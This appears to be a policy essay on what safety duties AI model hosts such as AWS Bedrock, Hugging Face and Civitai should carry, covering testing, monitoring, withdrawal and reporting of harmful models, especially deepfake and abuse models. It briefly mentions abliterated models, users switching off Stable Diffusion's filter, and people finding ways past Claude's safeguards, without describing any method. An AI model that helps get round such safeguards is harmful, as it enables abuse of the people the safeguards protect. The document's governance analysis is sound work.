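In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of their packages on npm. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the program. Matching uploads against these traces worked reasonably well because the infected packages shared the same malicious code. GitHub also announced stricter login rules for publishers.

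Removing software from a registry can also harm people who did nothing wrong. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew his packages from npm after a dispute over a name. One of them, left-pad, was only 11 lines long, but so many other programs relied on it that software projects around the world failed to build. Npm restored it within hours and later limited authors' freedom to withdraw packages. PyPI can now quarantine a suspicious project, which prevents installation while staff investigate and can be reversed. A model repository could do the same with a reported model.

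The comparison fails when a model harms someone other than the person who downloads it. Malware in a package harms the person who installs it, so users have good reason to report it. But a man who downloads a model to make fake nudes of a colleague gets what he wanted and will not report it, and the colleague may never learn which model he used.

GitHub has faced this problem with hacking tools. Gorwa and Veale analyse GitHub as a model marketplace because the two kinds of platform are so closely related. In March 2021 GitHub removed code showing how to attack Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and security researchers accused it of protecting Microsoft, its parent company. That June GitHub adopted a policy that explicitly allows such "dual-use" code for research. The policy bans using the site to deliver malware in an actual attack and lets GitHub restrict a tool that people are abusing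 very widely.

If Hugging Face applied that policy to abliterated models, most would probably stay online until there was evidence of widespread abuse. That would protect researchers, but a repository's staff cannot see what happens after a download, so the evidence would have to come from victims, police or security companies. GitHub was less tolerant of deepfakes. In 2024 it banned projects that are designed for, or promote, making non-consensual intimate images. Under that rule, staff again have to judge a general tool mainly by its author's description.

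### Which methods each host could use

The table compares what each method needs with what hosts have. A host may have what it needs and still not use the method.

| Method | What it needs | Managed catalogue | Open repository | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity checks | A verified name behind each product | Yes, it normally has a contract with the developer | Partly; it verifies some organizations, but anyone can upload | Partly; it knows the hosts it uses |
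| Review before listing | Time to test each product, and a standard to test against | Has the time, but no agreed standard for general models | Could test popular models, but not all of them thoroughly | Could test its list, but no agreed standard |
| Review of updates | Notice of every change | Yes if it runs the model; less if the developer does | Yes for files on the site; no for outside services that a Space calls | No, other companies can change the model |
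| Disabling after release | Control of the machine where the product runs | Yes for models it runs; otherwise it can cut off its customers' access | Yes for Spaces it runs; no for downloaded copies | Only for requests that pass through it |
| Matching known images | A list of hashes and access to the images | Yes, unless the system is sealed | Yes for pictures on the site | Yes, in transit |
| Matching known models | A list of banned models and access to the files | Yes for weights it stores | Yes for exact copies; unreliable for altered ones | No, it holds no weights |
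| Trusted reporters | Products that outside experts can find and test | Partly; experts can test the models but not find customers' private applications | Yes | Partly; experts can test the models but not see other customers' use |
| Appeals | A written rule and a reason for each decision | Partly; contracts leave much to the host's discretion | Yes, though some of the rules are vague | Partly; it can explain its own decisions but not another host's |
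| Transparency reports | Records of decisions, and a sample to estimate what staff missed | Has records; sampling customers' text raises privacy problems | Yes, it can sample public models and downloads | Has some records, but usually stores little text to sample |

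## Which safety duties should hosts carry?

A host can often do more to prevent misuse than the law requires. Some people argue for stricter duties because hosts are few, can intervene, and earn money from the models. These arguments apply much better to some hosts than to others.

### The case for duties on hosts

Hugging Face's 3 million models come from many uploaders, some of them anonymous or in countries where a regulator has no power, so it is much easier for the regulator to deal with Hugging Face itself. Kamachee and colleagues describe developers and distribution sites as the bottlenecks in the supply of sexual video models, because far more people modify and use the models than supply them.

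Hosts also profit. AWS charges customers by the token, and Hugging Face rents out computers by the hour to run Spaces. It seems fair for a company paid to run a model to bear some of the cost of preventing harm. The argument is weaker for free downloads, although they attract visitors who may later pay for something else.

Gorwa and Veale start from the point that models both contain content and act as tools. Researchers test whether a language model has memorized its training data by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file. If a simple prompt can retrieve illegal material, there is a good argument for treating the model like the material itself. Deciding what to do is harder when a model combines things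 it learned separately, for instance by making a singer's voice say words the singer never spoke, because the model holds no stored copy of the result.

A model can do more damage than a single picture or post, because someone can connect it to software that sends thousands of abusive messages. Gorwa and Veale conclude that hosts could be "a careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point", but doubt that hosts have the staff. They suggest that hosts search model descriptions for suspicious words, employ people to look for harmful models, and give complainants a standard list of the evidence needed, which they call an evidence pack. A woman reporting a model of her face might have to supply the prompt, the settings and several of the resulting pictures, so that staff could reproduce them. Gorwa and Veale do not expect a host to check every model for every harm.

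Bao Kham Chau and George He, whose article Senator Hassan cited, would go further and make some companies pay for misuse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) summarizes their argument that those with the resources to create the underlying models are the "cheapest cost avoiders". This idea from law and economics places liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a host could build a filter for $50,000, while its 1,000 customers would each have to spend $500 on their own, or $500,000 in total. The host should then build the filter.

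Chau and He mainly have in mind companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which rent out access to large models. Their argument applies less well to a repository, which cannot prevent misuse once someone has downloaded a file, however much it spends. They would let companies reduce their liability by limiting unidentified users to well-tested features and keeping records that link registered users' prompts to the outputs. Such records would be incompatible with zero data retention. Chau and He would also exempt developers that earn nothing from their models from liability, including the developers of many open models.

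*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties for companies that supply large amounts of computing power. These companies would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks and airlines already check their customers for governments. They could do some of this without reading anything private. The number of chips a customer rents, the hours of use, the electricity consumed and the traffic between machines help show whether the customer is training a model or running one.

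Heim and colleagues' proposal leaves out services that offer ready-made models, so it applies better to a customer who rents thousands of chips from AWS than to one who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock. A host cannot tell from electricity use whether Claude is writing a newsletter or a phishing email.

### What voluntary schemes ask of hosts

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) lists 15 measures for reducing the risks of open models and suggests who should take each one. The measures came out of a workshop held in April 2024 by GitHub and Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. The paper recommends that hosts focus mainly on moderation, which means taking complaints, reviewing them and acting on violations. It makes developers mainly responsible for testing, with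 support from people who adapt models or build apps.

Under this plan, a host's staff would also read a model's documentation to check whether it covers the training data, known weaknesses, safety tests and advice on safe use. For some models, they could do this before the upload. Srikumar and colleagues warn that such reviews could delay developers who release new versions often, and could make the host look more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

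A host that reads the documentation would catch careless developers more easily than dishonest ones. For example, the archivists who renamed celebrity models "Test model" could also have made up a safety test. Srikumar and colleagues also note that a host that runs models can monitor their use, so Hugging Face would have more duties for a model running in a Space than for a file it only offers for download.

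Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), expanded that November, also divides responsibility among developers, adapters, hosts and app makers. But when responsibility is divided, each company may assume another is doing the work. Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens, which is a good reason to name one company for each duty.

The child-safety commitments of April 2024 are more specific. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, organized them with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, names the ten original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The image-generation company Invoke also signed. Hugging Face was not among the 11. The signatories promised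 to minimize their hosting of other companies' models that generate child sexual abuse material, and to have clear rules against such models.

A year later, Civitai had kept only part of this promise. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that the company banned the models and checked their names, tags and sample images. But it did not test what new models could produce before hosting them, and had not gone back to test the older ones. It had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abuse material or other content that sexually exploits children, and had put 15 back with safeguards. Civitai told Thorn that it lacked the hardware and automated tools to test everything, and hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025.

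Hardware may be a smaller obstacle than Civitai suggested. According to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues, people trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024, or about 1,220 a day. If a basic test took two minutes on one graphics processor, two processors running day and night could keep up. The law is a bigger problem, because making child abuse images is a crime, even to test a model. Portnoff and Simpson explain that some models can combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children, so a host could instead test separately whether a model can produce each and look more closely at models that can produce both.

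Amazon and Microsoft linked to their own transparency reports instead of answering the questions, so Portnoff and Simpson's section on hosting has no entry for either company. Portnoff and Simpson write much more about Civitai's failings than about Amazon or Microsoft, largely because Civitai answered. The answers are self-reported, and Thorn did not audit them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The first draft, in July 2024, advised developers to measure the risk before release and collect information about misuse afterwards. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft with more attention to other companies in the supply chain. In comments to NIST, Thorn and All Tech Is Human used "AI provider" to mean a company that hosts models. In the EU's AI Act, a provider is normally the developer,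 so a rule copied from one document to another could apply to the wrong company.

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out a full list of duties for hosts. Kamachee and colleagues come closest for sexual deepfakes. They argue that a distribution site makes the harm worse if it does not actively look for models designed for abuse and remove them. This is a higher standard than waiting for complaints. In 2026, AI Forensics researchers built an automated test for undressing tools, which gives hosts one way to meet this standard.

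### Objections and replies

The argument that a model is a neutral tool is stronger for some models than for others. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who recorded television with its Betamax machines, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. A general image editor also has such uses, but it is harder to say this of a LoRA of a private individual that its uploader advertises for making nude pictures.

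The comparison with Sony's recorder also fails when the host runs the model. Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it, but AWS keeps the machine that runs the model, charges for each use and can turn it off.

Monitoring invades customers' privacy, but some kinds are less intrusive than others. Heim and colleagues suggest that computing companies keep basic records and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Srikumar and colleagues note that encrypted messaging services can reduce abuse without always reading messages. A host can likewise look for stolen keys, false identities and strange patterns of traffic.

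None of this would reveal a customer who quietly asks for help making a poison, so for the most dangerous models a host has to let software check the text. Storing the text is a separate decision. Chau and He's records would help show who made a fake recording, but the loss of privacy would be hard to justify for a weak model that writes product descriptions.

**Duties favour large clouds.** A testing programme that costs $2 million a year would take 0.02% of sales at a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue, and 40% at a start-up with $5 million. Heim and colleagues recognize that regulation could concentrate power in the largest companies. They want smaller firms to have access to the same verification tools, and suggest that agencies such as NIST support open-source versions.

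A law could also exempt small hosts from the most expensive duties. The number of downloads or requests a host handles would be a better measure of size than its number of employees, because a website with a small staff can distribute a harmful model to millions of people.

**Many uploaders will move elsewhere**, as Civitai's archivists did. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a marketplace launched in 2023 that uses peer-to-peer technology to spread files across users' computers, so that nobody can easily remove them. Earlier that year, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers, but people soon shared it over BitTorrent, another peer-to-peer system.

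Kamachee and colleagues answer that obstacles still reduce harm, and two image generators from 2022 give some support for this. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Stability AI let people download Stable Diffusion, and they could easily switch off its filter. Researchers got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images of particular people.

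DALL-E 2's record may look better partly because abusers could use Stable Diffusion instead. We cannot tell from the comparison how many would have given up if neither model had been available. But moving the files is easiest when another large, well-known host accepts them, as Hugging Face did. Common rules for the main repositories would at least push the files onto sites that fewer people can find.

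Heim and colleagues suggest an international body, like the one that coordinates money-laundering rules, to deal with customers who might move to another country. Governments could also sell advanced chips only to countries that joined, though the researchers warn that this carries significant risks. This approach might work for customers who need thousands of chips, but not for someone making a celebrity LoRA at home.

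**Hosts would have to judge models made by their rivals and by companies they invest in.** Amazon sells Claude, has a stake in Anthropic and develops competing models. Its stake did not stop it from sharing its researchers' findings, which led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Another host might ignore a fault in a model that earns it money, or treat a competitor's model more harshly. Hugging Face will face the same suspicion of bias if Nvidia completes its purchase of the company.

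Heim and colleagues think a computing company and a developer with close ties have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on such partnerships. A host could also publish its tests, apply them to its own models, and let developers appeal to someone outside the host company. An appeal may take weeks, so the host would need the power to suspend a dangerous model in the meantime.

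**Researchers need unrestricted models.** *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that open models increase competition and transparency, and that liability for later misuse would especially burden their developers. It recommends assessing marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology.

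In 2023 the institute found little evidence of such added risk. That finding is now out of date for sexual deepfakes, and open models have become much better at hacking. Asking about added risk is still useful, because removing a model may achieve a lot if it is the only one that can carry out a difficult attack, but achieves little if it is one of 20 similar uncensored models.

A repository could give approved researchers access to a model that it withholds from everyone else. Hugging Face similarly limited Meta's Llama 2 to people whose email addresses were on a list from outside the company. This is stricter than asking users for contact details that nobody checks, which Gorwa and Veale suggest may be "friction theatre". Still, it cannot guarantee that nobody will leak the model. Hugging Face staff wrote in 2022 that they could not find a way to ensure that people would use GPT-4chan only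 for research.

### Dividing the four duties

In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face who was responsible for preventing misuse of a Space. The table gives one possible answer for a Space, a managed catalogue and a downloadable file. It assigns each duty to the company or person with the most control and the best information, which is not always what current law requires.

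| Duty | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | An image-editing Space | A downloadable image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Anthropic tests the model; AWS tests the service it sells | The creator tests first; Hugging Face tests popular Spaces | The developer tests before release; the repository tests popular and reported files |
| Monitor | AWS | The creator installs a filter; Hugging Face looks for patterns across Spaces | Nobody can watch private use; the repository can watch uploads |
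| Withdraw | AWS, at Anthropic's request or on its own decision | Hugging Face | The repository, for new downloads only |
| Report | AWS, to Anthropic and the authorities | Hugging Face, to the authorities and the model's developer | The repository, for what it finds on its site |

**The managed catalogue.** Anthropic is best placed to test Claude for dangerous abilities because it trained the model and can change it. AWS should check that the version on Bedrock behaves like the one Anthropic tested, using a cheap audit like the one Gao and colleagues ran on hosted Llama models. If a customer fine-tunes a model, AWS could run a short safety test on the new copy before deploying it.

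Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* describes monitoring as an advantage of hosted access. On Bedrock, AWS has the duty to monitor. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic should have that duty because it operates Claude there.

The largest gap is in reporting, since AWS has no clear legal duty to tell Anthropic when someone finds a new way past Claude's safeguards. A notice could give the model version, the type of misuse and the technique, without the customer's name or documents. Anthropic could then fix the weakness for every host.

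Suppose a hobbyist publishes a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, that restores old photographs, and visitors discover that it can also make fake nude images of people. The creator chose the model and wrote the code, so they should try a few obvious harmful requests before making the Space public. Many hobbyists won't know how to add a safeguard, so Hugging Face could build an output check into its image-editing templates and leave it on by default.

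A hobbyist who runs a Space cannot review requests all day, so an automatic filter has to do most of the monitoring. Hugging Face can test the busiest Spaces itself and check the other Spaces of anyone who breaks the rules. If a Space sends pictures to an outside service, that service is better placed to screen them.

Only Hugging Face can be relied on to withdraw the Space, because the creator may ignore complaints or have lost interest. It can do so in stages. Gorwa and Veale suggest turning off features that let other programs use a model automatically, or keeping one-click deployment off until staff have reviewed the model. For a tool that generates nude images of real people on request, pausing the whole Space until the creator fixes it would be safer.

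Nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model once it is released, so the most important safety duty comes before release and belongs to the developer. A repository could refuse to list a very capable new model until the developer publishes its safety tests. Among the millions of smaller files, it could test those that are popular, have been reported, or come from an uploader with a record of violations.

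A repository has more control over a LoRA trained on its own computers than over one trained elsewhere. Civitai, for example, could check the training photographs before the model exists. If they all show the same woman, it could ask for evidence of her consent. It cannot check the photographs when a user trains the model at home and uploads only the finished file.

A repository can record who uploaded each file and when, and pass the hashes of banned files to other repositories. A law requiring it to monitor private computers would be pointless, but if the police later find a banned model on a suspect's computer, the upload record may be their only way to trace the person who made it.
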